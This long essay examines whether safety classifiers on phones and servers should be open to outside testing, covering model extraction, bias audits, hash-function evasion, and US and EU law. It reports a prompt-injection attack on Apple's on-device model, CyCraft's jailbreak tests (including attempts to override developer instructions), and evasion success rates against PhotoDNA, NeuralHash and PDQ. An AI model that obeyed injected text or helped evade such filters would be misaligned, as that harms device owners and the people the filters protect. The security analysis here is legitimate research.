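CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published trick but doubted that it would stop similar ones. It argued that the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom, because the same type of network had proved easy to fool in other fields. It admitted that there was no public evidence on whether files are as easy to manipulate as pictures. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition and that it hadn't been able to check the company edition. It nevertheless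 published the details it had withheld.

### A scam filter with open weights

WhatsApp's scam filter is meant to stop a similar adversary, but Meta has made the opposite choice about secrecy. According to Meta's *How We're Building Scam Alert* (2026), the company began a limited test of the filter in August 2026. If a user turns the filter on, a model on the phone checks messages from people outside the user's contacts and warns the user, but not the sender, about likely scams. The user can block or report the sender, continue the conversation, or mark the chat as trusted.

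Meta publishes the weights so that researchers can confirm that the model checks only for scams. Before the test began, Meta gave the weights to experienced machine-learning researchers through its bug bounty programme. It plans to expand the programme to cover ways of systematically evading the model.

Most of the protection concerns the model's integrity. Before any phone can receive a version of the model, Meta must record that version's fingerprint in a public log that another company runs and whose entries can't be changed. The internet company Cloudflare signs the fingerprint with a key that Meta doesn't have. The phone checks the signature, the log entry and the files, and won't load the model if any is wrong. When Meta wants to compare several versions, each phone picks one at random, so Meta can't choose which version a particular person gets.

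These checks protect the user against Meta, and against any government that might pressure it. Like Apple's root hash, the log doesn't show whether a file does only what its maker claims. Readable weights let outsiders test a neural network for hidden behaviour, though they can't prove that it has none.

Users have no reason to defeat these checks, because they can turn off the warnings if they don't want them. Only scammers gain from evading the checks, so the harm from Meta's openness depends on how much access to the weights helps scammers.

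The weights of a text classifier probably help an attacker less than those of an image classifier would. An attacker can use gradients to find a tiny change to every pixel of a picture, but can't change a word by 1%, and Guyomard and colleagues note that this makes altered text harder to produce. A scammer can more simply install WhatsApp on a phone, turn on the filter and reword a message until no warning appears. A program could do the same thing quickly. For comparison, Apple's classifier for text messages took 13.1 to 52.0 milliseconds per message on Agyemang and colleagues' virtual device, which would let a program try roughly 19 to 76 versions a second.

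Meta has not published figures on how many scams the model catches or how easily people can evade it, so the argument for openness is untested here. Meta can see approximate totals of warnings and of what users did next, but not who received the warnings or what the messages contained. It can tell from these totals when the model annoys people with false warnings, but it learns about missed scams only if users report them. Meta can send phones a new version of the model without updating the app, so it could respond quickly to a trick once it knew about one.

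### Documents that a language model reads

A language model on a phone reads emails, messages and notifications to summarise them. These texts come from other people and may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from the phone's owner. In this attack, called prompt injection, the adversary is whoever wrote the text and the victim is the owner.

Apple had evidently thought about a mild form of the problem in 2024. In the test version of macOS, AppleInsider found an instruction for summarising messages that told the model not to answer any questions in them. It also told the model to keep to its role "unless told otherwise", which is an odd exception because the model reads messages from strangers.

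In 2026 RSAC, an organiser of security conferences, reported that its researchers had used specially written text to get past the filters on Apple's on-device language model and make it follow their instructions. They had told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which came out in March 2026 according to El Español's *Los expertos dejan en ridículo a Apple* (2026). RSAC roughly estimated from the number of App Store reviews that from 100,000 to more than a million people were using apps that could have exposed them to the attack.

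The secrecy of Apple's filters didn't prevent this attack. The researchers succeeded without being certain how the filters worked, according to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*. They didn't need the weights either, because any app is allowed to send text to the model, as AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* notes. There was no sign that criminals had used the attack. Apple hasn't explained its fix in detail, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it blocks this type of attack or only the examples that RSAC sent.

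### The systems compared

The systems differ in what their makers hid and in whom they have to stop:

| System | What the maker kept secret | Main adversary | What exposure allowed | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCore | Unpublished weights, without encryption | Senders of nude pictures | Three altered harmless pictures, all blurred | Unknown |
| Communication Safety | Little, since researchers may inspect the code | Strangers who contact children | No attack in Apple's account, only possible ones | A new operating system version |
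| Apple Intelligence filters | Some instructions in plain files, other rules encrypted | The owner, or whoever wrote a text that the model reads | Knowledge of categories and gaps, while the 2026 attack needed no weights | About five months for the 2026 attack |
| Cylance's malware detector | Encrypted model and code that was hard to read | Writers of malware | A trick that worked on 50% to 90% of malicious programs | Three days for a first patch, with doubts about the home edition |
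| Scam Alert | Not the weights | Scammers | Tests of the model by outsiders, with no published results on evasion | A new model by download |

Cylance's three days and Apple's five months can't be compared fairly. Cylance was responding to a public attack and could update its product by itself, while RSAC kept its findings private until Apple had shipped new operating systems. A quick patch may also be narrow. Cylance could remove the features behind one trick in a weekend, but its network still had to judge programs by features that the programs' authors control.

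## Extracted models as a means of outside testing

Someone who has extracted a filter can use the copy to check the filter as well as to fool it. The tests of SafetyCore and Cylance's detector looked for inputs that cause errors. Outsiders may also want to know how often a filter errs on ordinary pictures, and whether it errs more often for some people than for others.

### What a copy makes possible

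Someone testing a filter through an app has to send or photograph each picture, and usually learns only whether the app blurred it. With a copy of the model, a tester can run thousands of labelled pictures through it and get the score for each one.

The scores show what would happen at other thresholds. Suppose the filter that hides pictures of dogs wrongly hides 0.1% of long-haired cats and 0.1% of short-haired cats at its current threshold of 0.9. A person who sees only the app's decisions would conclude that the filter treats both kinds alike. The scores might show that at a threshold of 0.5 it would hide 4% of long-haired cats but only 2% of short-haired cats. A tester could then warn the maker before it lowered the threshold.

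Extracted copies also let a tester compare versions of a model. If the old and new versions each wrongly hide 200 of 10,000 cat pictures, the error rate hasn't changed, but the new version may hide mostly long-haired cats while the old one hid long-haired and short-haired cats equally. To notice this, the tester has to run both versions on the same pictures, which is difficult without a saved copy once an update has replaced the old version on every phone.

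A tester can also check whether a model reacts to things other than its target. A dog detector with a single output can't report protest banners separately, but it might give them a high dog score. If a tester runs 3,000 pictures of banners through the model and it hides none of them, the true share of such pictures it would hide is probably below 0.1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of pictures). This doesn't rule out a reaction to a particular banner that wasn't in the test.

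### Faces on Instagram and TikTok

In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) tested image models in the Instagram and TikTok Android apps to find out what the apps infer about people from pictures and whether the models work equally well for different groups.

The team ran the models inside the apps and did not take the weights. It had tried published extraction techniques without success, according to *A Glimpse Into the Pandora’s Box*, its later article about the project. Another reason was that extracting the models would have violated the apps' terms of service, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Popular social media mobile apps extract data from photos on your phone*.

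The researchers instead modified Android to record what the parts of each app passed to one another. They searched these records for signs of a model, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and traced the path from the picture to the scores. Then they fed in their own pictures and read the results. DeMistify works similarly, but its developers used it to show how people could misuse models.

TikTok's model estimates the age and sex of any face in front of the camera. In a dark room, the researchers pointed the phone at a screen showing pictures from FairFace, a public collection of faces labelled with age group, sex and one of seven ethnic groups. In two weeks they collected results for 44,903 pictures in which the app had detected exactly one face.

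The model greatly overestimated the ages of young children. Its median estimate for those aged 0 to 2 was 13, which is also the minimum age for a TikTok account. The median estimates fell within the correct age group only at around age 40. Among young people, the model estimated ages more accurately for Asian faces than for others. Its estimates of sex were least certain for Black people.

TikTok's chief executive had told the US Congress that the company would compare the age users gave with the videos they posted. The app saves this model's estimates in an encrypted file on the phone, but the researchers didn't find out what it does with them. So the test shows that the model would be a poor age check, but it doesn't show that TikTok uses it as one.

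Instagram's model gives each picture that a user selects for a Reel, a short video post, 512 scores for things such as beards, landmarks and food. To test it on facial features, West and colleagues generated artificial faces of men and women from four ethnic groups and checked most of the labels by hand. They measured how well the scores separated pictures with a feature from pictures without it. A result of 100 means that every picture with the feature scored higher than every picture without it, and guessing would give 50:

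| Feature | Group with the lowest result | Group with the highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Asian women, 78 | White men, 94 |
| Sunglasses | Indian women, 82 | White men, 96 |
| Long hair | White women, 65 | Black women, 83 |
| Blonde hair (five groups only) | White men, 71 | Black women, 99 |
| Braids | Indian women, 15 | White men, 84 |

No group had the worst result for every feature. The result of 15 is much worse than guessing and means that Indian women with braids usually got lower braid scores than those without. Some of the differences may come from the image generator, which might draw the same feature more clearly on some faces than on others.

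The researchers also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and looked for scores that had nothing to do with the picture. The score for the Great Wall of China was highest for Asian women, and the score for nudity was highest for white men. A filter with this bias might wrongly blur more pictures of white men. But the researchers included any concept whose average score exceeded 0.15 in at least one group, so the result doesn't show that a filter with an ordinary threshold would have blurred any of these faces.

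Nearly all the statistical tests showed significant differences between groups. This is unsurprising, because a sample of tens of thousands of pictures makes even small differences detectable. A median estimated age of 13 for babies and toddlers is more informative than a significant result alone.

Neither the paper nor the team's later article reports a response from TikTok or Instagram. When the researchers reanalysed Instagram after publication, they found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts. An earlier study by members of the team had a clearer effect. After they reported that Cisco's Webex was extracting measurements from the microphone while users were muted, Cisco stopped the practice.

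Some users said they changed their behaviour after seeing the results. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), researchers showed 21 people examples of what the two models produce, and 17 of them answered a survey two weeks later. According to *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, eight of the 21 said they had reduced their use of the apps, and one had uninstalled TikTok. The study was small, and participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

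Comparable tests of nudity, age or scam filters on phones still seem rare. Guyomard and colleagues, for example, tested whether they could fool SafetyCore but didn't measure how often it makes mistakes on ordinary pictures of different people.

### How many pictures a test needs

Suppose the dog filter, at its lower threshold, hides 4% of pictures of long-haired cats and 2% of pictures of short-haired cats. A tester with 100 pictures of each would expect four mistakes on the long-haired cats and two on the short-haired cats, but could easily get three of each by chance. The typical chance error in the difference between the two rates is 2.4 percentage points, larger than the 2-point difference itself.

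The usual formula for the number of pictures needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

Using 1.96 limits the tester to a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 1,140 pictures of each kind, the tester would expect about 46 mistakes for long-haired cats and 23 for short-haired cats.

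Comparing more groups requires more pictures of each. Seven groups, as in FairFace, make 21 pairs, and a 5% risk of a false discovery for each pair would produce about one false discovery on average. If the tester divides the 5% among the 21 pairs, the critical value rises from 1.96 to about 3.04, and each group needs about 2,200 pictures.

Rare errors are even more demanding. To distinguish 0.04% from 0.02%, the tester needs about 118,000 pictures per group. West and colleagues obtained one usable TikTok result every 27 seconds on average. The table compares that pace with a copy that takes a twentieth of a second per picture, a speed chosen for illustration:

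| Comparison | Pictures in total | At 27 seconds each | At 0.05 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4%, two groups | 2,280 | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| 2% and 4%, every pair of seven groups | 15,300 | 5 days | 13 minutes |
| 0.02% and 0.04%, two groups | 235,000 | 73 days | 3 hours |

Having a copy of a model doesn't make it any faster to collect and label the pictures needed to test it. A tester needs many harmless pictures of people from each group to measure how often a nudity filter wrongly blurs such pictures. The tester also needs nude pictures, whose subjects agreed to this use, to measure how often the filter misses nudity. Outsiders can't legally collect child sexual abuse material for a test.

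### Testing through an official interface

Some makers let developers query their models, so a tester doesn't need to extract the model or modify the phone. In 2025 Apple gave app developers access to its on-device language model. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft tested it that June on a pre-release version of macOS and described the testing in *A First Look*.

CyCraft tested Apple's model with 2,280 prompts meant to make it produce forbidden content. The model scored 99.5% for resisting them, compared with 92.9% to 98.6% for three other models. It blocked only 70.4% of 196 attempts to override a developer's instructions. Another language model graded the answers in both tests.

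Those tests used fixed lists of prompts. In another test, CyCraft had a language model repeatedly rewrite each of 50 harmful requests in response to the answers from Apple's model. Thirteen of the 50 (26%) produced technical details that CyCraft's reviewers thought an attacker could use. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a score of 99.5% on a fixed list is weak evidence of how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

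The interface also made it hard to see which defence had worked. Apple trains the model to be cautious, and separate software scans its input and output. The scanner usually stopped openly malicious requests, so CyCraft had little chance to observe the model's own caution. A tester with copies of both could run each without the other. CyCraft's benchmark also contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the scanner blocks harmless requests, although testers could measure this through the interface too.

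Apple recommends that developers emphasise important instructions in capital letters. When CyCraft did this, the share of blocked attempts rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, which it called a significant gain. In a sample of 196 attempts, that is 11 more blocked. If the two runs had used different prompts, the typical chance error in the difference would have been about 4.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gain. CyCraft used the same prompts both times, which makes the evidence stronger if few attempts were blocked only in the first run, but it doesn't report how many were.

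Testing through an official interface has two advantages over testing an extracted model. Other people can repeat the test without legal risk, and the tester sees the behaviour of the complete system that apps use.

### What a copy leaves out

Testing a copy can show how often the model makes mistakes on particular kinds of pictures, but not how often people encounter those pictures. Suppose the dog filter hides 90% of dogs and 2% of cats. If one in ten of the pictures a user receives shows a dog and the rest show cats, then 17% of the pictures it hides are mistakes. If only one in a thousand shows a dog, the filter hides about 90 dogs and 2,000 cats in every 100,000 pictures, and 96% of the hidden pictures are mistakes. The copy is identical in both cases, so only the maker or the users can supply the share of pictures that show dogs, and a maker that has promised not to collect data from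 phones may not know it.

An extracted model also leaves out anything that happens on a server. People who extracted NeuralHash could measure how often it produced collisions, but they couldn't test Apple's second hash or find out how carefully its employees would have reviewed the matches. A tester who found a high error rate in the first step might therefore overestimate how many innocent people the whole system would report.

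The maker normally keeps the training data. A tester who finds that a model works badly for one group may suspect that the training data contained too few pictures of that group, but can't confirm it from the weights. Guyomard and colleagues tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from SafetyCore's model and failed.

Finding a model or some code on a phone doesn't prove that an app uses it. West and colleagues found code in TikTok for judging beauty and facial expressions, but it never ran during their study. Instagram had a database with columns for scores such as smiling and food, but every value was zero. An app may also download another model later, so a test that finds nothing suspicious applies only to what was on the phone at the time.

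### One copy for everyone

Test results from one phone apply to other phones only if they run the same software. In a 2021 document defending its photo-matching system, Apple argued that because it distributes the same signed operating system to all users worldwide, it could not give selected people a different hash function, threshold or list, even under coercion. It said at least five times in the document that security researchers could check its claims by inspecting the code.

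Inspecting models extracted from user devices can help outsiders detect secret targeting. The operator of a server can treat one account differently without anyone noticing, but a company that tampers with a file everyone receives also gives everyone the evidence. A single researcher who finds it can warn all the others.

But even when researchers can inspect files, they may not do so for a long time. NeuralHash had been on iPhones for eight months before Ygvar reported that it was there. Apple's announcement of the photo-matching system had given researchers more reason to look for it, but a company that wanted to hide a function wouldn't make such an announcement.

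The argument is also weaker for apps than for Apple's operating system. West and colleagues had to adapt their tools to each installation because the scrambled names in the code can vary between devices and app versions. They also noticed that both apps seemed to run fewer functions while the analysis software was attached. Apps often do this to protect users from tampering, but a tester may then not see everything the app does on an ordinary phone.

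Apple treated people who make inspection easier inconsistently. Corellium sells virtual iPhones, which run Apple's operating system on an ordinary server, where researchers can pause it, look inside and undo changes. Apple sued Corellium for copyright infringement in August 2019, and later also accused it of illegally bypassing technical protections. In December 2020 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Corellium's copying was fair use, partly because the product helped security research. The companies settled the remaining claims in August 2021, days before Apple published the document that invited researchers to inspect its code. A few days after publishing it, Apple appealed against the fair-use ruling.

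In 2023 an appeals court upheld the main part of that ruling, and the companies settled the rest of the case later that year. Apple could argue that there was no contradiction, because it objected to a business that sold copies of its software without requiring customers to report the flaws they found, and since 2020 it has lent special iPhones to researchers it selects. Still, an inspection is less independent if the inspected company decides who gets the tools. Whether makers should have to grant access is a separate question from whether they may sue people who get access without their help.

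### Licences and trade secrets

A tester who copies a model may break a contract, reveal a trade secret or violate copyright law, and permission under one of these bodies of law doesn't guarantee permission under the others.

The contract is usually the licence or terms of service that a user accepts when installing an app. Many forbid reverse engineering. A company can close a violator's account or sue for breach of contract. West and colleagues consulted their university's lawyers, created new accounts for the tests and avoided contact with other users.

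Trade-secret law leaves room for outside testing. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 explicitly excludes reverse engineering from the improper means of acquiring a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. A model on a phone that the tester has bought seems to qualify on both grounds.

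The EU rule doesn't protect a person who has a legally valid duty not to acquire the secret, and companies may argue that a licence banning reverse engineering creates such a duty. American courts have enforced such bans as contracts in some cases. However, EU law on computer programs gives lawful users a right to observe, study and test how a program works while running it, and a licence can't remove that right. The right applies more clearly to testing a model inside the app than to extracting it, because EU law permits users to decompile program code only for narrower purposes, mainly to make other programs compatible with it.

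Publishing a copy of the model is riskier than testing one privately because it may infringe copyright. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is uncertain, since a training algorithm produces them. A tester can avoid much of this risk by publishing the error rates and keeping the file private.

### Section 1201 and AI research

In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act creates a further obstacle. Congress added it in 1998 to give copyright owners more protection in the digital environment, according to the Library of Congress's 2024 rule. It generally forbids people to bypass technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Even if the weights aren't copyrighted, the app around them contains program code that is.

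Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws. It might cover a test of whether altered pictures get past a nudity filter. A study of whether the filter blurs more harmless pictures of one ethnic group than another is harder to describe as security research.

Researchers therefore asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which includes bias and harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), a group that promotes legal protection for security research, supported the request along with several academics. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (2024) cites an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and professionals wrote that fear of legal action was discouraging independent studies. The NTIA, which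 the Copyright Office must consult, also wanted to enable such research.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. One reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The open letter shows that many people were worried, but not how many had abandoned a study because of section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said that an exemption would not have solved the problems the researchers described. For example, an exemption would not restore a tester's account after a company suspended it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Wilson stressed the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply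 is not within the scope of 1201".

This reasoning partly reassured supporters of the request. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the rule confirmed, as the Hacking Policy Council had asked, that the techniques used in this kind of research don't violate section 1201.

That helps a tester like CyCraft, which sends prompts through an official interface and bypasses nothing, but it is much less reassuring for someone who wants to extract an encrypted model. law.co.il's *Researchers of AI Aren’t Exempt from Digital Millennium Copyright Act Restrictions* (2024) concludes that bypassing encryption remains illegal even for this research. A model without encryption, like SafetyCore's, leaves a tester with less to bypass. Encrypting a model file may therefore deter honest American testers more than criminals, because criminals can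 ignore the law and copy the decrypted model from memory, while a university's lawyers may stop a study before it begins.

The next round of exemptions is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, people had until 24 August 2026 to request new exemptions, and the Office has grouped the requests into ten classes. The Office's summary names only a few subjects, such as the repair of computer programs and medical devices, and doesn't mention AI research. Supporters must submit their first comments by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March.

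The Office intends to recommend renewing all the existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider because opponents objected. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their exemption until October 2030. If AI research is among the new classes and the Librarian approves it this time, the exemption would begin in October 2027.

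## Should safety classifiers be open to evaluation? The arguments and their premises

In an open evaluation, testers independent of the maker have enough access to a classifier to find its errors, and are free to publish what they find. A maker can allow this by publishing the weights, accepting queries, inviting auditors to its offices or answering questions about a secret list. The case for each method depends on what the classifier does and where it runs.

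Four examples cover most of the range. They are a nudity filter that ships on every phone, a fraud model on a bank's server that scores payments, a list of hashes of illegal images that companies compare with uploads, and a filter that checks what people ask a language model and what it answers. The usual arguments for and against openness rest on premises that hold for some of these and fail for others:

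| Premise | Nudity filter on phones | Fraud model on a server | Hash list of illegal images | Language-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers can get the secret | Yes | Rarely | Rarely, though they may get the hash function | Yes, if it runs on the device |
| People need to contest its decisions | Hardly, they can look at the picture | Yes, it may block their money | Yes, a match may lead to a police report | Sometimes, if the provider closes accounts |
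| The maker can repair it quickly | Partly, by sending out a new model | Yes | The list yes, the hash function no | The rules yes, the weights more slowly |
| The secret may reveal sensitive material | Perhaps the training pictures | Perhaps customers' payments | Perhaps the listed pictures | Perhaps users' messages |
| Knowing what it detects helps people evade it | Hardly | Yes | Yes | A little |

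### Does secrecy mainly blind honest testers?

The best-known argument for openness has two premises. The first is that determined attackers can get a classifier even if it is kept secret. The second is that honest testers often can't, because they obey licences and laws or don't have weeks to spend extracting it. If both are true, secrecy mostly keeps out the people who would report errors.

This describes the nudity filter on phones fairly well, but not the fraud model, because an attacker would have to break into the bank or bribe someone to get the weights. Hiding those weights from outside testers also hides them from most criminals.

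Companies use PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft introduced in 2009, to find known child sexual abuse material on their servers. Abelson and colleagues note that Microsoft provides it only under a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders nevertheless worked out a likely description from public documents, and in 2021 somebody leaked a compiled copy. Athalye suggests in *Inverting PhotoDNA* that the secrecy explains why researchers had studied the function so little. Fifteen years after its release, Steinebach (2024) still found little detailed information about its performance. His tests in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* showed that it was robust to lossy compression but less robust to another common kind of edit.

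A full mathematical description came even later, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026). The paper described a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large collection of test images, and identified several weaknesses in PhotoDNA's design. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks work on the version now in use. Anyone with the leaked copy could therefore have been looking for such weaknesses for about five years before the paper appeared, though it is unknown whether any offender did.

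A defender of secrecy could reply that PhotoDNA went 12 years without a public copy, longer than most software lasts. But during those years it ran mainly on servers, where people uploading pictures couldn't experiment with it freely. A function that ships on millions of phones is unlikely to stay secret that long.

### An open hash function and a secret one

Facebook took the opposite approach with PDQ, a perceptual hash whose source code it published in 2019. Organisations still keep their lists of PDQ hashes private, so PDQ comes close to following Kerckhoffs's principle that an enemy may know the method. If secrecy made a hash function much harder to evade, PhotoDNA should do better than PDQ in the same test.

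In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested evasion attacks on 100 ordinary photos. The attacker saw only the hashes and could make up to 5,000 queries per photo. An attack succeeded if it changed more than 30% of the hash without altering the picture too much. The best of six methods succeeded 92% of the time against PhotoDNA, 28% against NeuralHash and 1% against PDQ.

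PDQ, whose source code is public, did far better than the secret PhotoDNA, which suggests that a hash function's design matters more than whether it is secret. But Madden and colleagues tried only black-box attacks, because makers usually keep such functions private. The test therefore leaves out the main advantage that openness gives an attacker, since anyone can use PDQ's source code to calculate which changes to a picture matter most.

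The limit of 5,000 queries also makes all three functions look safer than they are on a phone. Madden and colleagues call their limits realistic, but also say that slow hashing software restricted how many queries they could run. At 100 queries a second on the attacker's own phone, 5,000 queries take 50 seconds. Jain and colleagues had allowed up to 8 million, which would take about 22 hours. Madden and colleagues give that attack a 73% success rate against PDQ.

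Madden and colleagues conclude that all three functions are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with their 92% result against PhotoDNA. They propose flipping a tenth of the hash's bits at random, which reduced the best result against PhotoDNA to 27%. Apple's planned system couldn't have used this defence, because a single wrong bit would have prevented a match.

Some companies have published entire filters for language models. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025. Both are language models that classify whether a text breaks a set of rules. Developers give gpt-oss-safeguard the rules in writing, so they can keep the rules private and change them without retraining the model.

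When a safety filter's weights are open, developers can measure its errors on their own users' messages before adopting it. Attackers can also practise on their own copy, and a trick that works may carry over to every product that uses the filter. They still have to work out which filter a product uses and with what rules, but people can often do this by trial and error.

### Errors that makers miss

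Makers may also overlook errors or play them down. Outside testing helps with this only if the maker can't prepare for the test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers who know the test cases can change a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Suppose testers publish 1,000 cat pictures to check whether the filter that hides pictures of dogs also hides cats. The maker could add them to its training data, and the next version might then pass the test perfectly while still hiding 2% of other cat pictures. To prevent this, the testers can keep their pictures private and choose new ones at random for each test. A set of test pictures, like a cryptographic key and unlike a model's weights, can be random and is fairly easy to replace, so testers may have a better use for secrecy than makers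 do.

One objection to opening classifiers to evaluation is that makers know their own systems best and have strong reasons to avoid embarrassing mistakes. This is more convincing for the fraud model than for the nudity filter. Customers and card companies tell the bank about many of the frauds it missed, whereas the maker of a private filter on phones has promised not to look at users' images.

Even the bank can't easily tell whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. It mostly finds out when a customer complains, so a bank that makes complaining difficult will also have unreliable figures on its own false alarms.

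### What a person needs to contest a decision

People who are wrongly flagged need a way to contest the result, and secrecy can prevent them from doing so. But this argument supports publishing the weights only if people need the weights to show the classifier was wrong, and usually they don't.

When the nudity filter blurs a picture, the recipient can open it and look. If a language model refuses a harmless question, the user can rephrase it. But a user whose account the provider has closed needs a person to read the conversation, and someone accused because of a hash match needs a person to compare the pictures.

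American law gives companies a reason to make this comparison before they report anyone. Caudill explains in *On Apple, Privacy, and Device Control* that a court treated NCMEC, the organisation that receives the reports, as part of the government. Opening a file that nobody at the company has seen therefore counts as a government search under the Constitution, but NCMEC may open a file that an employee has already viewed.

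The fraud model is harder, because nobody can tell from a payment alone whether it was honest. A customer needs to know why the bank blocked it, and Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union may have a right to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. But very precise explanations would reveal the model. Suppose the bank tells a customer that the amount, £400, added 0.8 to the fraud score. If the score is a weighted sum, the weight per pound is 0.8 / 400 = 0.002. A complete explanation would reveal the weight of every factor in the decision, and a criminal could learn the remaining weights from a few more blocked payments.

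The bank can avoid this by naming the main reason in words and having an employee review the case. The customer then has to trust that this is the real reason. Casper and colleagues report that explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs are often misleading, because they fail to identify what caused the decision. An auditor who can see the model's internals could check a sample of explanations on the customers' behalf, without the bank publishing anything about the model.

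### When the maker can't patch a flaw

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker first, wait for a repair and then publish. Waiting makes sense because a programmer can often correct the faulty code, and users who install the new version are safe from that flaw. A learned model has no faulty lines of code to correct, and retraining it may leave similar attacks working, so disclosure could help attackers without producing a real repair.

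Hash lists have the same problem. When somebody alters an illegal picture to avoid a match, the list's keeper could add the altered picture's hash. Jain and colleagues designed their attack to produce such different alterations of the same picture that nobody could predict them and add their hashes in advance. They also warned that a longer list would cause more false matches.

False matches could increase quickly as the list grows. Suppose a list has a million entries and an ordinary photo has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any particular entry. The photo then has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching some entry. If the list's keeper adds 1,000 altered versions of every picture, the list grows to about a billion entries and the chance rises to about one in a thousand. Of the 4.5 billion pictures that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017, the original list would have wrongly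 flagged about 4,500 and the expanded list about 4.5 million. An attacker could still evade the expanded list with a single alteration that it didn't include.

Replacing the hash function would be better, but Madden and colleagues count more than 70 companies that use PhotoDNA. All of them would have to change their software, and the organisations that hold the original pictures would have to compute new lists of hashes. Someone who reports a flaw to Microsoft privately may therefore wait a long time for a full repair.

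The fraud model is the quickest to change. The bank can update it on its own server in an afternoon, add a rule for one kind of payment and watch whether losses fall. A filter on a language model is in between, since its maker can change written rules much faster than weights. Phone filters can also get new weights fairly quickly, but the new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access on the grounds that faults are hard to repair. Testers who see only inputs and outputs can do little more than give the maker examples of failures to train on, which may hide the fault without removing it. Testers who can see inside the model may be able to find the cause. If testers find that the dog filter hides pictures of one breed of cat because it has learned to react to a certain kind of collar, the maker can look for more pictures with such collars, with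 and without dogs. This is still more of a hope than a routine method, and Casper and colleagues themselves describe the tools for interpreting models as imperfect.

Disclosing a weakness can also be worthwhile even if nobody fixes it. A parliament that is about to require scanning on phones needs to know how easily people can evade it, and a company that relies on a weak filter can add a second check. Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing how often the attack succeeded, without publishing instructions for it.

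### Help for unskilled attackers

The argument that publication helps unskilled attackers starts from the fact that most people who want to get past a filter can't write an attack. Weights alone don't help them much, but a finished program helps them a great deal. They may not even need a program if the filter is on a language model, since they can copy and paste a text that works.

Researchers disagree about what to release. Athalye posted both the code and the trained networks for reconstructing pictures from PhotoDNA hashes, and Madden and colleagues posted the code for their experiments. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, offer their code and trained networks only to researchers and organisations whose requests they have checked.

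Withholding a tool doesn't stop skilled people from writing their own. Hawkes and colleagues adapted a public method for translating one kind of image into another and trained it for 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. With NeuralHash, people published software within days for making false matches. Still, a few months' delay may be enough if the maker can replace the filter in that time, and the public loses very little when a tool is withheld if the researchers publish their results.

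The distinction between skilled and unskilled attackers matters less for the fraud model. Fraud is profitable, so skilled criminals can sell tools and advice to unskilled ones whether or not researchers publish anything.

### Can a hash give away the picture?

Publishing a classifier or a list could also harm the people in the pictures used to make it. This risk has received the most attention for perceptual hashes. Microsoft has said that a PhotoDNA hash can't be reversed to recreate the picture.

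Strictly speaking, the original picture can't be recovered from a PhotoDNA hash alone, because the hash is only 144 bytes long and an enormous number of possible pictures share it. But almost all of those pictures are meaningless noise, and a neural network trained on many pairs of photos and hashes can be used to guess what sort of photo a new hash probably came from.

Athalye trained such a network using the leaked copy of PhotoDNA. It turned hashes into 100-by-100-pixel pictures in which people could make out rough faces and body shapes. The quality depended on the training pictures, and a network trained only on faces tended to produce faces even when the original showed something else. Athalye chose most of the published examples for their quality but also included five random ones.

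Hawkes and colleagues were concerned about Take It Down, an NCMEC service that helps people remove sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. The person's device computes a PDQ hash of each picture and sends only the hash to NCMEC, which shares it with platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports with 89,000 hashes. NCMEC promised on the service's website that nobody could recreate a picture from the hashes.

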